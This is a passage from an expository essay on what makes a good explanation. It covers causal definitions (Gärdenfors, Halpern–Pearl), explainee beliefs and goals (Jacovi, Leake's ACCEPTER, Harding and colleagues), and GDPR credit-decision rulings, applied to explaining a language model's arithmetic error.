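| Was Alice in Rome? (A) | Was it sunny there? (B) | Did she visit a salon? (C) | Was being in Rome a cause of the tan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
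| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Alice says, "Because I was in Rome." If that is true, being in Rome was an actual cause of her tan, and only two of the five situations remain. Suppose Bob initially thought all five were equally likely. His probability that it was sunny in Rome rises from 3/5 to 1, although Alice never mentioned the weather. His probability that she went to a salon falls from 4/5 to 1/2.

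Bob learns some of this from the word "because". If Alice had just said that she had been in Rome, he could have ruled out only the two situations in which she stayed away. In one of the remaining three, she had a wet week in Rome and then went to the salon, so his probability of sun would have risen only to 2/3.

Whether her answer helps Bob also depends on what he knows. If he had heard that it rained in Rome all week, or had already known about the trip, he would still wonder about the tan.

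Gärdenfors's definition gives sensible results here. If Bob had considered all eight combinations of A, B and C equally likely before he saw Alice, his probability of a tan would have been 5/8, and hearing about Rome would have raised it to 3/4. But the definition also counts some facts as explanations when they explain nothing. A falling barometer makes rain much less surprising but doesn't cause it. Harding and colleagues give the example of John Jones, who takes birth control pills. For someone who knows that the pills prevent pregnancy but doesn't know whether men can get pregnant, learning that Jones takes them makes it much less surprising that he isn't pregnant, even though the pills aren't the reason.

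### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl keep Gärdenfors's idea that an explanation is relative to what someone knows, but they replace the rise in probability with actual causation. In the basic version of their definition, the explainee knows the structural causal model and is unsure only about the *context*, meaning the values of the exogenous variables. Let K be the set of contexts that the explainee considers possible. A fact X, which may have several parts joined by "and", explains E relative to K if it meets four conditions:

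- **EX1.** E is true in every context in K. The explainee takes the explanandum as established.
- **EX2.** In every context in K where X is true, X is a sufficient cause of E. (A *sufficient cause* in their sense is an actual cause, possibly with irrelevant facts attached.) The explainee can therefore see that X, if true, would be a cause.
- **EX3.** No smaller part of X satisfies EX2. This removes the irrelevant facts.
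- **EX4.** X is false in at least one context in K and true in at least one. The explainee doesn't already know X, and hasn't ruled it out.

"Alice was in Rome" fails EX2 because, in the situation where the week was wet and she went to the salon, she was in Rome but the salon gave her the tan. "Alice was in Rome and it was sunny" passes all four conditions. "Alice was in Rome, it was sunny and she bought a hat" fails EX3. "Alice went to a tanning salon" passes because the salon is a cause in every situation where she went, including the one where the Roman sun would have been enough. "Alice is tanned" correctly fails EX4.

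The verdicts change with what Bob knows at the start:

| What Bob knows besides the tan | Situations left | Complete explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 5 | "She was in Rome and it was sunny"; "she went to a salon" |
| It was sunny in Rome | 3 | "She was in Rome"; "she went to a salon" |
| Alice was in Rome | 3 | "It was sunny there"; "she went to a salon" |
| It rained in Rome | 2 | None |

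In the last row, Bob can infer that Alice must have gone to a salon, so he has no gap in his knowledge to fill.

Oddly, the salon in the table counts as an explanation even if Alice has never been to one, because the definition refers only to what the explainee considers possible. Halpern and Pearl point out that anyone who wants explanations to be true can add that requirement, and we surely want this for explanations of AI systems.

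Most people would accept "I was in Rome", and although it isn't a full explanation, Halpern and Pearl call it a *partial explanation*. Its goodness is the probability that X is a cause of E, given that X is true and the explainee knows E. With Bob's equal priors, that is 2/3. If he were 90 per cent sure of the sunshine, given the trip and the tan, it would be 0.9.

Explanations of single outputs from a language model will usually be partial. Someone who knows how parameter names affect Gemma but hasn't seen the animation script might ask why one response misstated the range. If we treat the measured error rates as exact, the names were a but-for cause of at least 25 of the 26 wrong answers, so the explanation "the parameters were called max and min" has a goodness of at least 0.96. The explainer can't make up any shortfall from 1 by adding more, because it comes from Gemma's random draws.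 Those are exogenous variables, and the definition allows only endogenous variables in an explanation.

However, high goodness isn't enough. If someone investigating a forest fire slightly doubts that the air contained oxygen, because some other gas might have sustained the fire, then the presence of oxygen passes EX4 and is a very good partial explanation. But learning that oxygen was present hardly raises the probability of a fire, so its explanatory power is low. The same is true of the electricity supply to Gemma's data centre.

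Halpern and Pearl also change the measure of explanatory power so that it counts only the cases in which X causes E. Alice is tanned in three of the four combinations in which she is in Rome, but Rome is a cause in only two of them, so its explanatory power drops from 3/4 to 1/2. The explanatory power of the falling barometer drops to zero. They admit they have no rule for weighing explanatory power against goodness, or against the probability that the explanation is true.

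Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, restate the definition without structural causal models. Their version works with any theory of when counterfactuals are true, including Lewis's, which is based on the possible worlds closest to ours. They split the causal requirement into two conditions. Bringing X about must produce E in every situation the explainee considers possible, and wherever X and E are both true, at least one part of X must belong to an actual cause of E.

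In one example, two children throw rocks at a bottle. The explainee knows that Suzy threw and that the bottle shattered, but not whether Billy also threw or, if he did, whose rock arrived first. "Suzy threw" is not an explanation, because Billy's rock may have broken the bottle first, but "Suzy and Billy both threw" is, because one of their rocks must have broken it.

The general version also allows explanations that contain "or", which Halpern and Pearl had banned because a long list of alternatives could pass EX4 if it left out one possible cause of the fire, while the full list would fail. This distinction seemed artificial. They advised putting the alternatives into a single variable instead, such as "there was an arsonist". Halpern and Pass don't need such a variable, but they have to limit which facts one may hold fixed when testing for a cause, because otherwise everything becomes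 a cause of everything else and the definition is useless.

### Facts the explainee already knows

EX4 has trouble with a case that Halpern and Pearl themselves borrow from Gärdenfors, though it looks harmless because telling people what they already know seems pointless. In the case, Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of working in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows the dangers of asbestos but not where Johansson worked needs to hear about his job, while someone who knows about the job but not the dangers needs to hear how asbestos fibres cause cancer.

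Halpern and Pearl agree with this, and offer a general definition for explainees who are unsure how causes work. It defines an explanation as a pair: some causal information and a fact X. But EX4 still requires that the explainee not already be certain of X. Johansson's acquaintance is certain that Johansson worked with asbestos, so the pair "asbestos causes lung cancer, and he worked with asbestos" fails EX4. Under the general definition, the pair therefore doesn't count as an explanation for the acquaintance, who lacks only the causal information.

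The programmer who asked Gemma about the animation script is in the same position. The programmer can see in the open script that the parameters are called max and min, but doesn't know that such names can influence Gemma's output. This situation must be common when explanations cite something in the prompt, because the person asking has often written the prompt.

We can avoid the problem by treating the causal link as a fact with its own variable. We already have N, for names that suggest a range, and E, for the error. We add L, which is 1 if Gemma tends to follow such names, and O, which is 1 if something else is enough to produce the error. If we ignore the random draws, E = (N and L) or O. This is the same function as for Alice's tan, where N was Rome, L was the sun and O was the salon. The programmer knows N, so he is like Bob when he knows that Alice was in Rome. "It was sunny there"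 was a complete explanation for Bob, so "Gemma tends to follow such names" is a complete explanation for the programmer.

This repair risks producing an empty explanation. Halpern and Pearl note that adding a variable to a model can create an explanation where there was none, and that people have long done this by crediting gods with puzzling events or by naming a cluster of symptoms. If L meant only "whatever it is that makes Gemma err on this script", it would be as empty as saying that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". L has content because it also implies what should happen under other names, several of which the pipeline tested.

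Halpern and Pass instead treat EX4 as an optional condition that makes an explanation "nontrivial", so a known fact can be an explanation, though a trivial one. This doesn't help the programmer much, because as far as the programmer knows, the names may not have affected Gemma's answer, and Gemma may simply have got the arithmetic wrong. The names alone therefore fail the causal requirement, and the explanation still has to include the link between the names and the wrong answer.

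Stating a known fact can also be informative because of what it leaves out. In an example from Harding and colleagues, Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one cause, but wonders whether another is that he forgot Charlie's birthday the week before. While Charlie is out of the room, he asks Alice, who says, "Because you were late." Taken literally, this tells Bob nothing new, since it is true whether or not the birthday matters. But he can reason that Alice would have mentioned the birthday if it did, so he apologises only for being late. The example is a little contrived, because Alice has time to name just one cause. Still, her answer violates EX4 and is plainly better than saying nothing.

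Someone who hears that Gemma's error came from the parameter names will probably assume that the rest of the script didn't matter. That assumption is safe only if the investigator checked the rest of the script and the explainer would have mentioned any other cause found there.

### Degrees of belief

EX4 also treats knowledge as all or nothing, when people usually hold beliefs with more or less confidence. Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026), in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, base their definition on counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. They argue that a definition must also consider how strongly the explainee already believes each fact the explanation could offer.

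Applying Gärdenfors's measure to Alice and Bob with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Before they meet, Bob is 99 per cent sure that Alice went to Rome, thinks sun and rain there equally likely, and gives a 10 per cent chance that she went to the salon. If these are independent, his probability that she will be tanned is about 0.546. Learning for certain that she went to Rome would raise it only to 0.55, while learning that it was sunny would raise it to 0.991. The trip and the sun play the same part in the causal model, and neither has an effect without the other, but almost all the value for Bob comes from hearing about the sun. If he had been sure of the sun and doubtful about the trip, hearing about the trip would have been more valuable.

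Mahon and colleagues use their definition to examine why language model outputs are hard to explain well. The difficulty arises for any account of explanation that depends on the user's prior beliefs. The facts a user can readily understand are mostly about the prompt, and the user already believes those. The facts that would be new are mostly about the network's activations, but learning that a certain activation was high doesn't make Gemma's answer any less surprising to someone who has no idea how that activation affects the answer. A useful explanation has to supply causal links that the user lacks, and an explainer writing for thousands of users can't know which links each of them lacks.

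### What explainees add for themselves

Bob could safely add the sun to Alice's answer because he knows how people get tans. Most people don't know how a neural network gets from an input to an output, so when an explanation skips a step, they may fill it in with what they know about human beings.

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, examine how this goes wrong. They draw on research into the everyday concepts that people use to make sense of behaviour. Their main example is a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on its camera led the software to misread a 20 km/h speed limit sign as 50, and the car, now going too fast, hit a bump that it hadn't detected and left the road. They expect people to sort such a story into four parts:

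- *Representation causes* are things in the world that affected how the actor saw the situation, here the sign and the debris.
- The *internal representation* is how the actor saw it. The software took the limit to be 50.
- *External causes* affected the outcome without affecting the representation, as the bump did.
- The *contrast case* is what would have happened otherwise. With a clean camera, the car would have read the sign correctly.

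If an explanation omits one of these, the explainee is liable to make it up. Jacovi and colleagues examine several common methods of explaining AI systems and find that each omits at least one.

*Feature attribution*, for instance, marks the parts of an input that most affected the output. Suppose a classifier labels the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and the explanation underlines a phrase that includes "Mexican". The reader learns which words mattered, but not which aspect of their meaning mattered or what change to them would have changed the label. One reader may think the classifier responded to a country and wonder whether "Best Indian" would change the label, while another may think it responded to a type of food and wonder the same about "Best fish". These readers will expect different behaviour on other reviews, even though they read the same explanation.

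*Concept attribution* has the opposite gap. It identifies a recognisable concept that a network represents, but not what in the input caused the network to represent it. For example, a classifier might label a cat as a carnivore because it mistook long blades of grass in the background for whiskers. If the explanation is only that it detected whiskers, a reader who can see whiskers in the photograph will assume that the classifier detected those. The explanation is accurate but incomplete, and the reader will wrongly predict how the classifier labels photographs with similar grass and no cat.

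A written explanation such as "because it has whiskers" leaves out the same things. Jacovi and colleagues think ordinary language may make the problem worse. They cite a study in which both AI students and people without AI training attributed human-like mental powers to AI systems based on explanations, and did so more strongly when the explanations were in natural language. Jacovi and colleagues' own cases involve an imagined explainee, so they show how a misunderstanding could arise but don't measure how often it does.

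The explanation of Gemma's error can lead to the same kind of mistake. A programmer who is told that Gemma relies too heavily on parameter names may picture a hurried colleague who glanced at "max" and didn't read the function. That colleague would probably get it right if asked to slow down and check. Gemma might too, but that prediction is based entirely on the comparison with a person, and nothing in the renaming experiment supports it.

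Jacovi and colleagues suggest two remedies: stating every part of the story that matters, so that the explainee has less to invent, and letting explainees try further inputs and correct their ideas when the system does something unexpected. They count an explanation as successful when the explainee's picture of the system is *coherent*, meaning that further observations don't contradict it. Faithfulness helps make the picture coherent, but they don't consider it necessary, partly because people accept explanations from one another without a guarantee that they are correct.

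That standard is easier to apply than Hempel and Oppenheim's demand for truth, but it depends on how hard people look for contradictions. Jacovi and colleagues accept this and leave it to society or regulators to decide how much searching is enough. The programmer who thinks of Gemma as a hurried colleague has a coherent picture of it until someone asks Gemma to slow down and it again gives the range as 2 to 9.

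## Explanations that serve the explainee's goals

Two people with the same gap in their knowledge may still need different explanations because they have different goals. Sometimes the difference shows in the question. In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980) treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, which contrasts a fact with a range of alternatives called the *contrast class*. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam ate it rather than someone else, or why he ate the apple rather than some other food.

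The contrast affects which causes are worth citing. If we ask why a car crashed at this bend and not at any of the others, the answer may be that this bend is sharp. If we ask why it crashed there today and not on other days, the sharpness doesn't explain it, but the driver's sleepiness may. Similarly, the parameter names help explain why Gemma gave a range of 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. They don't explain why Gemma made the mistake when another model got the same script right, since the names were the same for both models.

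Even with the contrast fixed, there may be several true answers. Leake (1991), in *Goal-based Explanation Evaluation*, describes a company that went bankrupt because of bad management and high local taxes, either of which would have been enough. A local politician who wants to prevent more bankruptcies can do something about taxes but has no say in who manages a private company. A shareholder in another company, in a state with low taxes, has no use for the point about taxes but should worry about bad managers. Both explanations are true, and each is nearly worthless to one of the two people. (Since either factor was enough, lower taxes would not have saved this particular company. The politician's explanation is useful only for other companies, with better managers.)

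### A program that checks explanations against goals

Leake, a computer scientist, concluded that a theory of good explanations should start from what people need the information for. In his account, a surprising event, or *anomaly*, reveals an error in someone's picture of the world and gives that person new goals, such as avoiding harm next time. Each goal leads to a plan that requires particular information. Getting that information is the *explanation purpose*, which determines the checks an explanation has to pass.

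His main illustration is a company whose managers promise not to lay anyone off. A week later, rumour has it that they will lay off a fifth of the staff. The news can give rise to nine different purposes:

| Who asks | Purpose | An explanation that would do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who trusted the promise and doubts the rumour | Connect the event to things already believed | A newspaper found a secret memo with the timetable |
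| The same person, hoping not to be wrong again | Find the false belief behind the surprise | The manager, who seemed trustworthy, is dishonest |
| A laid-off worker who wants a warning next time | Find predictors | The falling share price forced the company to cut costs |
| A politician who wants the jobs back | Find points of repair | Taxes were too high |
| A laid-off worker wondering whether to wait | Clarify the situation to predict what follows | The cause is foreign competition, which will last |
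| A worker who still has a job and wants to keep it | Find causes the worker can control | With no union, the staff had contracts that gave no security |
| The manager, who wants to deflect blame | Find what other people contributed | An outside expert shaped the decision |
| The owner of another factory | Find the motives for the decision | The managers' reasons for preferring layoffs to more advertising |
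| A consultant with a theory about layoffs | Derive the event from the theory | A demographic trend that the theory covers |

Each of these explanations is enough only for its own purpose. For example, starting a union may well prevent the next round of layoffs but is unlikely to reverse this one, so the politician can't use the explanation about contracts.

Leake built part of this account into a program called ACCEPTER, which reads short news stories and judges explanations of the surprising events in them. It works as follows:

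1. The program takes in a story one fact at a time and uses stored patterns of ordinary events to form expectations.
2. When a fact conflicts with its expectations or beliefs, it reports an anomaly.
3. It retrieves candidate explanations from a library of general patterns, such as "if a car won't start, the battery may be dead".
4. A human user picks a candidate and tells the program what the explanation is for.
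5. The program traces the chain of inferences from the proposed causes to the event, and tests the causes along the dimensions that matter for that purpose.
6. If some set of causes passes every test, the program accepts the explanation. Otherwise it reports the problem, and the user can try another candidate.

There are nine dimensions in all:

- *Predictive power*: the cause makes the event likely.
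- *Causal force*: the cause brings the event about and isn't merely a sign of it.
- *Timeliness*: the cause comes early enough for a warning to be useful.
- *Distinctiveness*: the cause differs from what normally happens.
- *Knowability*: people can observe the cause or test for it.
- *Independence*: no earlier fault will bring the cause back as soon as somebody fixes it.
- *Repairability*: there is a known way to fix the cause.
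- *Blockability*: the person in question can stop the cause from occurring.
- *Desirability*: the cause is itself a good or bad act, which matters when assigning praise or blame.

One of the stories is about the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded shortly after its launch on a cold day in 1986. The explanation being tested is that the cold made the seals in a booster rocket brittle, so the booster exploded when the pressure inside it rose after ignition. The user asks whether this would help an astronaut prevent another explosion. ACCEPTER first finds that the launch has causal force and that an astronaut can block it by refusing to fly. But the launch comes only minutes before the explosion, so the astronaut needs an earlier warning. Launches are too routine to serve as one, but the cold can because it is unusual for a launch day, comes early enough, makes the failure likely and is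 easy to detect. The program accepts the explanation, which implies that an astronaut should refuse to fly on cold days. "The boosters burned through" is also true, but nobody could observe that in time to stop the launch.

An explanation can be acceptable for one purpose but not for another. In a story about the recall of a defective car, ACCEPTER accepts the manufacturer's poor quality control as an explanation when the purpose is to predict defects. When the purpose is repair, it rejects that explanation and accepts one that identifies the broken part. Likewise, the parameter names that led to Gemma's mistake are blockable for a programmer but not for Gemma's developers.

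The purpose of an explanation also determines when it is complete enough. Someone who knows little about cars may notice that a used car often fails to start on cold mornings. Cold can't fully explain the failures, since the car sometimes starts anyway, but it is enough of an explanation to justify keeping the car in a garage. Leake even allows people to leave incompatible explanations unresolved. A police officer who has to arrest a murderer needn't decide whether the motive was jealousy or money if both explanations implicate the same person.

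ACCEPTER handled about 20 stories and 30 explanations, using causal rules and annotations that its builders wrote in advance. It shows that one can state what several purposes require of an explanation precisely enough for a computer to check. The program does not implement the first half of Leake's sequence, from anomaly to goal to purpose, so the user has to supply the purpose.

### What an explanation is worth to a listener

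The program accepts or rejects an explanation, but it doesn't measure how much better one acceptable explanation is than another. Harding and colleagues propose such a measure. They model explanation as a conversation in which the listener has to choose an action a. His reward, R(a, w), also depends on the true causal situation w. Their model has three characters:

- The *literal listener* takes a message m at its word. When he hears "because X", he rules out every situation in which X was not an actual cause, and scales up the probabilities of the rest. (This is how Bob worked out that it had been sunny in Rome.) He then picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected reward). The larger β is, the more reliably he picks the best one.
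- The *speaker* knows the true situation. For her, the usefulness of a message, U(m, w), is the average reward that the literal listener will get after hearing it. She picks each message with probability proportional to exp(β′ × [U(m, w) − Cost(m)]), where the cost covers the effort of producing and understanding the message.
- The *pragmatic listener* asks why the speaker chose this message over the others. He gives each situation a probability proportional to Prior(w) × P(m | w), where P(m | w) is the chance that the speaker would choose m in situation w. He then picks an action in the same way as the literal listener.

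The goodness of an explanation is the pragmatic listener's expected reward with it, minus his expected reward without it:

Goodness(m, w) = Σₐ P(a | m) R(a, w) − Σₐ P(a) R(a, w).

If this is negative, the speaker would have done better to say nothing.

In their main example, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob, who lives nearby and also has a thatched roof, asks Alice why. He already knows about the thatch and the drought, but not whether either of them causes fires. He considers four causal structures equally likely, and he would like to replace his own roof only if thatch matters:

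| | Only the roof matters | Only the drought matters | A fire needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the roof | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the roof | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose that a fire needs both a thatched roof and a drought. Alice can truthfully say "because the roof was thatched" or "because there was a drought". Each answer rules out one of four possible structures, so each gives Bob about 0.4 bits of information. (The basic Halpern–Pearl definition would reject both answers, because Bob can imagine a structure in which the cited fact caused nothing.) But the answer about the roof is more useful to him. With no explanation, Bob's expected reward for keeping the roof is −1/2. Hearing about the roof lowers it to −1, which steers him towards the right choice of replacing it. Hearing about the drought raises it to −1/3, because it rules out a structure that favoured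 replacing the roof.

If we set β to 1, ignore costs and let Alice always choose the more useful of her two answers, the model gives these results:

| What Alice says | Chance that a literal Bob keeps his roof | Chance that a pragmatic Bob keeps his roof | Goodness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38% | 38% | 0 |
| "Because the roof was thatched" | 27% | 27% | 0.11 |
| "Because there was a drought" | 42% | 73% | −0.35 |

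The answer about the drought is true but harmful, because a pragmatic Bob reasons that Alice would have mentioned the roof if it mattered. He concludes that it doesn't matter and probably keeps the roof.

The benefit of the other answer is less certain because it depends on Bob making imperfect decisions. Even before Alice spoke, replacing the roof had the higher expected reward, 0 against −1/2. If Bob always chose the option with the higher expected reward, he would replace the roof whatever she said, and both answers would score zero.

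Alice could also say that the fire needed both the thatch and the drought. That rules out three of the four structures, but it helps Bob no more with his roof than mentioning the thatch alone. If the longer answer takes any more effort to produce or understand, the speaker in the model prefers the shorter one.

Harding and colleagues argue that Alice is doing more than giving advice in the form of an explanation. They imagine a second Bob, who wants his house to burn down so that he can collect the insurance, and who would otherwise replace the roof because he dislikes how it looks. He should do the opposite of what the first Bob should do, but the fact about the roof is the more useful one for him too, so Alice can choose the right explanation without knowing which Bob is asking.

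### When the goal is unknown

Often the speaker knows even less about what the listener wants. For such cases, Harding and colleagues replace the listener's real goal with a *manipulation game*. The listener picks one variable to change. Background conditions are then drawn at random, according to how common they are, and he scores a point if some change to his variable would alter whether the explanandum holds. His reward is his average score.

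Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a drought 80 per cent of the time and 10 per cent of houses have thatched roofs. If a fire needs both, changing the roof makes a difference whenever there is a drought, so a listener who picks the roof scores 0.8. Changing the weather makes a difference only to thatched houses, so picking the drought scores 0.1. Alice should therefore mention the roof. If either factor is enough, the roof scores 0.2 and the drought 0.9, so she should mention the drought. Under the model, a speaker should cite the unusual cause when an outcome needs both and the usual cause when either is enough. Psychologists have found the same pattern in the causes people cite.

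The game also gives a reason not to blame Gemma's wrong answer on the data centre's electricity supply. The error occurs only when the power is on and the script's parameter names suggest a range. Suppose the power is on 99.9 per cent of the time, 30 per cent of scripts have such names, and we ignore the randomness in Gemma's output. Changing whether the names suggest a range would then change the outcome in 99.9 per cent of cases, while switching the power on or off would change it in only 30 per cent.

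Harding and colleagues argue that several familiar virtues of explanations follow from their measure, so that nobody has to impose them as separate rules:

- *Relevance to the listener's interests.* The measure rewards this directly, as the roof example shows.
- *New information.* Suppose that Bob may be deciding either whether to replace his roof or whether to move somewhere without droughts. At first, both causes are equally worth mentioning. Once he knows that the drought was a cause, it becomes better to mention the roof.
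- *Invariance.* The manipulation game rewards causal relationships that hold under many background conditions.
- *Brevity and plain wording.* If two flatmates both drank Bob's milk, it is better to name both, unless the longer answer costs more than it adds. "The most noteworthy event of the year caused the fire" is a poor substitute for "the short circuit caused the fire", because it takes more effort to understand.
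- *The right level of detail.* If Bob is buying targets for Sophie the pigeon, "because it was scarlet" leads him to buy too few colours and "because it was coloured" too many.

In each case, they chose a small set of possible situations and their payoffs, so the examples show only that the measure can produce these virtues. The pigeon example works because Bob is rewarded only for buying exactly the right colours. If the shop sold only scarlet targets, all three answers would be equally useful to him. Harding and colleagues accept this, and say that the best explanation for a listener with odd beliefs or interests may lack some of the usual virtues.

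The manipulation game also represents some goals poorly. It rewards control over events of a certain kind, and the score for each variable doesn't depend on what happened on the occasion being explained. This is acceptable for someone who wants to change future outcomes, but not for someone who wants to know who was to blame or whether to contest a decision, because they care mostly about that one occasion.

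### Developers, auditors and people affected by decisions

With AI systems, an explainer often knows roughly who is asking and why. For example, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes how different people would use highlights, the words in a text on which a classifier based its decision. A developer wants to know whether the model looked at the wrong words or drew the wrong conclusion from the right ones, because the two faults need different repairs. A person who disputes the decision can object that the model ignored something important, or that the highlighted words support a different outcome. There may be grounds for such an objection even if the system worked exactly as its developers intended.

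An auditor has to look beyond the single case. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) lists questions that an explanation of a decision may need to answer, including what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the outcome, and whether the same factor was decisive in a different decision. The last question matters for judging whether the decision-maker is consistent. Suppose a lender refused someone because of a short credit history. That may be a true and sufficient answer for the applicant, but an auditor also needs to know whether the lender accepted others with equally short histories.

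Some true information about causes is of no value to the people who use a system. *Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022) describes a hospital tool for detecting sepsis. The clinicians weren't interested in what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment was the same regardless. They wanted to know what data the tool used, how its makers had validated it and which decisions it could support. No action open to the clinicians depended on the cause, so an explanation of it would have had a goodness of zero in Harding and colleagues' terms.

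Nyrup and Robinson conclude that it makes no sense to call a system explainable without saying to whom and for what purpose. One of their examples is a model that predicted whether patients would regain consciousness after a brain injury, and was right for 88 per cent of patients outside its training data. Its creators called it interpretable because it is a simple formula with nine inputs, such as the patient's age and the activity in known regions of the brain. Nyrup and Robinson agree that a neuroscientist can easily compare the formula with earlier research. A doctor deciding on treatment may still need information that the formula doesn't give her.

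The purpose an explanation should serve isn't always the one the explainee has in mind. People may disagree about what an explainee ought to be able to do, and that is a disagreement about values. A company might be content if its explanations persuade customers to accept its decisions, while a regulator might insist that customers be able to contest those decisions.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided case C-203/22, which considered what such an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The refusal was puzzling because her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitled her to "meaningful information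 about the logic involved", and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it.

The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that the explanation must enable the person assessed to understand and challenge the decision. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can tell which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because that is neither a concise nor an intelligible explanation. The log of all Gemma's arithmetic would be inadequate for the same reasons.

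The Court also said that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell the customer how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. Such counterfactual information is therefore one suitable way to meet the requirement, but the wording does not demand it in every case. It also leaves open which variations to mention. Suppose that either a higher income or a different address would have got her the contract. If she wants to apply again, she needs to hear about whichever of these she can change. If she wants to argue that the company should not have considered where she lives, she needs to know that her address mattered, even if she doesn't plan to move.

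Harding and colleagues assume a fully cooperative speaker, but a credit agency has its own interests and may not want to give the customer an explanation. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts expect of explanations under the GDPR, allows for this by treating the parties' interests as anywhere from aligned to conflicting. Under the Court's ruling, a company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the competent authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A national law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

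*Explanation for Whom?*, a 2026 paper, argues against writing a separate explanation for each audience, even if everyone needs something different. It starts with a developer and a regulator who both read the same feature-attribution plot carefully and still disagree about whether it explains anything. The usual criteria, such as faithfulness and stability, concern how the plot relates to the model and have little to do with whether it answers either person's question.

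The paper proposes that explanations should be *hospitable*, meaning that a single record of each decision would give a marked answer to each of several legitimate questions. Where the answers diverge, the record would show the difference instead of merging them into one verdict. For the credit assessment, one entry might show that a higher income would have changed the result, and another that applicants from the customer's district fare worse than similar applicants elsewhere. With separate documents, the customer might see only the first and the auditor only the second. However, somebody still has to decide which questions are legitimate, and a company would have an interest in keeping that list short.

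### Whether anything can explain anything

If purposes decide which explanation is best, a suitable purpose could seemingly make anything an explanation. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised this objection against van Fraassen in 1987, concluding that on his theory almost anything can explain almost anything. On that theory, the context of a question determines both the contrast class and the *relevance relation*, meaning how an answer must bear on the fact. Suppose someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and not on another day that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets would then count as an answer.

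Cani (2016) replies in *The Pragmatics of explanation* that the objection misunderstands the role of context. Along these lines, one could defend van Fraassen by saying that the context includes the theories the people in the conversation accept, so when a historian asks about Kennedy, the context already rules out astrology. But this doesn't help when everyone in the conversation believes in astrology.

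Harding and colleagues reply more directly by fixing one relevance relation for all why-questions. An answer has to cite an actual cause, and the listener's goals only determine which cause is best to cite. The stars had no influence on the date of Kennedy's death, so their positions can't explain it, whatever the listener's purpose.

Harding and colleagues apply the same idea to van Fraassen's example of a death on the road. A physician attributes the death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defect in the brakes and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen took this to show that the relevance relation itself varies with context. Harding and colleagues think that all four people are citing parts of one causal model, for audiences with different decisions to make. The speaker's profession matters only as a clue to the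 audience. If the physician had seen the crash and a court asked whether the driver was distracted, talking about haemorrhages would be unhelpful.

Van Fraassen's story of a tower is a harder case for this reply. It reverses the flagpole example, because the tower's shadow seems to explain its height. The owner says he chose the height in feet to match the age Marie Antoinette would have reached in the year he built it. A servant says the owner chose it so that the shadow would cover a certain terrace at sunset. But if the servant is right, the owner's plan for the shadow determined the height. The plan came before the tower, so the explanation still runs from cause to effect.

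Leake's paper contains a good test of the claim that goals only affect which true causes an explanation gives. In a scene from the film *Breaking Away*, a used-car salesman on a test drive with a customer brakes suddenly to avoid a cyclist, and the car dies and won't restart. He tells the customer that he must have put expensive petrol in it by mistake, and that this car hates expensive petrol. He knows this is false, but it draws attention away from the car's condition and suggests that it is cheap to run, so it suits his purpose better than the truth. Leake cites the scene to show that for some goals a valid explanation is undesirable. If a good explanation is one that serves the goals of the person giving it, then the salesman's false explanation counts as an excellent one.

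Harding and colleagues' measure gives the opposite result, because it counts only the listener's reward, and the customer is about to buy a bad car. But their equations don't require the speaker's message to be true. Suppose that only the drought mattered in the thatched-house fire, so Bob should keep his roof. Suppose also that someone had let off a firework nearby, and that Bob considers a fifth structure, in which only the firework mattered, as likely as the other four. If he always takes the better bet, the true answer, "because there was a drought", still leads him to replace a good roof, while the false answer, "because of the firework", leads him to keep it. If Alice can mention only the roof, the drought or the firework, the false answer has a goodness of 1 and the true one 0.

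The simplest repair is to allow only messages that are true in the actual situation. We can then judge faithfulness separately from usefulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, for instance, define the faithfulness of an explanation of a neural network by how closely the activations it implies match the real ones at each layer. This definition doesn't depend on the explainee. We can use a standard like this to decide which explanations are right, then choose among those according to the explainee's goals.

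Nyrup and Robinson prefer not to make truth part of the definition of a good explanation. They imagine an AI system predicting that a patient won't come out of a coma, and the patient's relatives, who believe in astrology, asking why. If the only purpose is to help the relatives tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not, an astrological explanation counts as good. They accept this result, but add that a coherent story is rarely the only purpose, and that offering the relatives nothing more would be paternalistic. They would rather argue openly about which purposes matter than settle the issue by definition. That is reasonable in medicine, where some people think comfort should come first for the dying. For most explanations of AI systems, a truth requirement is safer, because without one a company could declare that the purpose of its explanations is to reassure people.

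Requiring the explanation to be true would not stop the salesman from misleading, though. He could have said, "It died because I braked so hard for that cyclist." That may well be true, since the car was running until he braked, but it hides the state of the car just as effectively. The manager in Leake's layoffs example does the same thing by pointing to the outside expert's part in the decision. We also have to ask whose goals guided the choice among the true causes. Suppose a credit agency's system refused a customer because of both her short credit history and her address, either of which would have been enough. If the agency mentions only the credit history, it has cited an actual cause, but she may spend a year improving her record, apply again and be refused because of her address.

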